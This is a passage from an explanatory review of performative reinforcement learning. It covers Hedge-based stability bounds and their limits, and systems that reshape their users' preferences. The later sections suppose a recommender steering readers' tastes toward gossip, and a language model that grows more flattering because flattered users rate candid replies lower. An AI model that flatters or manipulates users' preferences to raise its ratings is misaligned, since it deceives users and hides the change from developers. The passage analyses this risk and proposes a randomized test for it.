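e^(η·w(s)·Q(s, a)),

and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here w(s) is how often the policy visits the state, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a there and then following the policy, and η is the step size. After T deployments, the system chooses at random among the T policies it has used. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are A actions, the possible gain that remains under the local measure is at most

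√(S ln A/(2T))/(1 − γ)².

This holds even if the environment changes abruptly when a policy crosses a cutoff. But guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes about 690,000 deployments with two states, two actions and γ = 0.9, where values can be as high as 10.

For global stability, Mandal assumes that the transition probabilities stay within a distance ε_P of a fixed reference. They can jump within that range, and rewards can change in any way. A version of Hedge without the weights w(s) then reduces the global gap to at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³, plus an error that shrinks with more deployments. When γ = 0.9, the first term is 900ε_P, so the bound is useful only if ε_P is below about 0.01.

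It's unclear how much of this remaining gap is unavoidable. The two-door example implies a permanent gap proportional to ε_P². Mandal also proves a larger lower bound, proportional to ε_P, but only for a system that has made at most K/(24ε_P²) attempts, where K is the number of actions. With 20 actions and ε_P = 0.1, that limit is 83 attempts.

When there are several learners, each can still reach local stability without any assumption about the environment, but global stability can fail even if the environment's rules are fixed. In the two-door example, a second player choosing between A and B would cause the same problem.

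### When a system changes what its users want

Recommenders and chatbots are common examples of systems whose environment adapts to them. Mandal and colleagues note that recommenders have repeatedly changed who uses a platform and how people use it. Rank and colleagues expect users of recommenders and chatbots to adapt gradually, as they learn how a platform behaves. Sahitaj and colleagues suggest that an AI assistant may change its users' preferences, and that competing agents could exploit this.

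These examples motivate the theory but don't test it. The experiments in these papers all used simulated environments, so they provide no evidence about how real users' preferences change. The search experiment with real users measured only immediate clicks, so it doesn't provide this evidence either.

In the video app, users lost trust but still wanted the same things. If a system changes what people want, it changes the reward itself, and the optimal policy may no longer be desirable. Suppose readers of a news app like 60% of serious articles and 50% of gossip. A steady supply of serious articles leaves their tastes unchanged, but after months of gossip they like 80% of gossip and only 30% of serious articles.

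| Policy | Share liked, by readers' original tastes | Share liked, by the tastes the policy produces |
|---|---|---|
| Serious articles | 60% | 60% |
| Gossip | 50% | 80% |

Both policies are stable, so if the app starts with serious articles, retraining won't change that. But gossip is performatively optimal in the long run, because the definition uses the tastes that the policy produces. An algorithm that searches for the optimal policy would therefore steer readers by changing their tastes, even though they originally preferred serious articles. In the video app, the same kind of search would have protected users from clickbait, since losing their trust also cost the app money.

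A language model trained on its users' ratings fits the same framework. The conversation so far is the state, the reply is the action, and the rating is the reward. Suppose people who often receive flattering replies start rating candid ones lower. Retraining on the new ratings would then make the model more flattering. Someone who saw only the ratings couldn't tell whether the model had learned users' preferences or changed them.

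The existing guarantees are of little use for such a model. Conversations have far too many possible states for most of the theorems, and a developer that releases a new model every month deploys only 12 times a year.

A developer could test whether policies change users' preferences by randomly assigning users to different policies for several months and then offering everyone the same choices. But this test works only if people react to their own experience. If trust in the video app depended on its general reputation, a trial of clickbait on 1% of users would hardly affect that trust. The developer would estimate the value of clickbait at about 85, but it would be only 57 after a full rollout.
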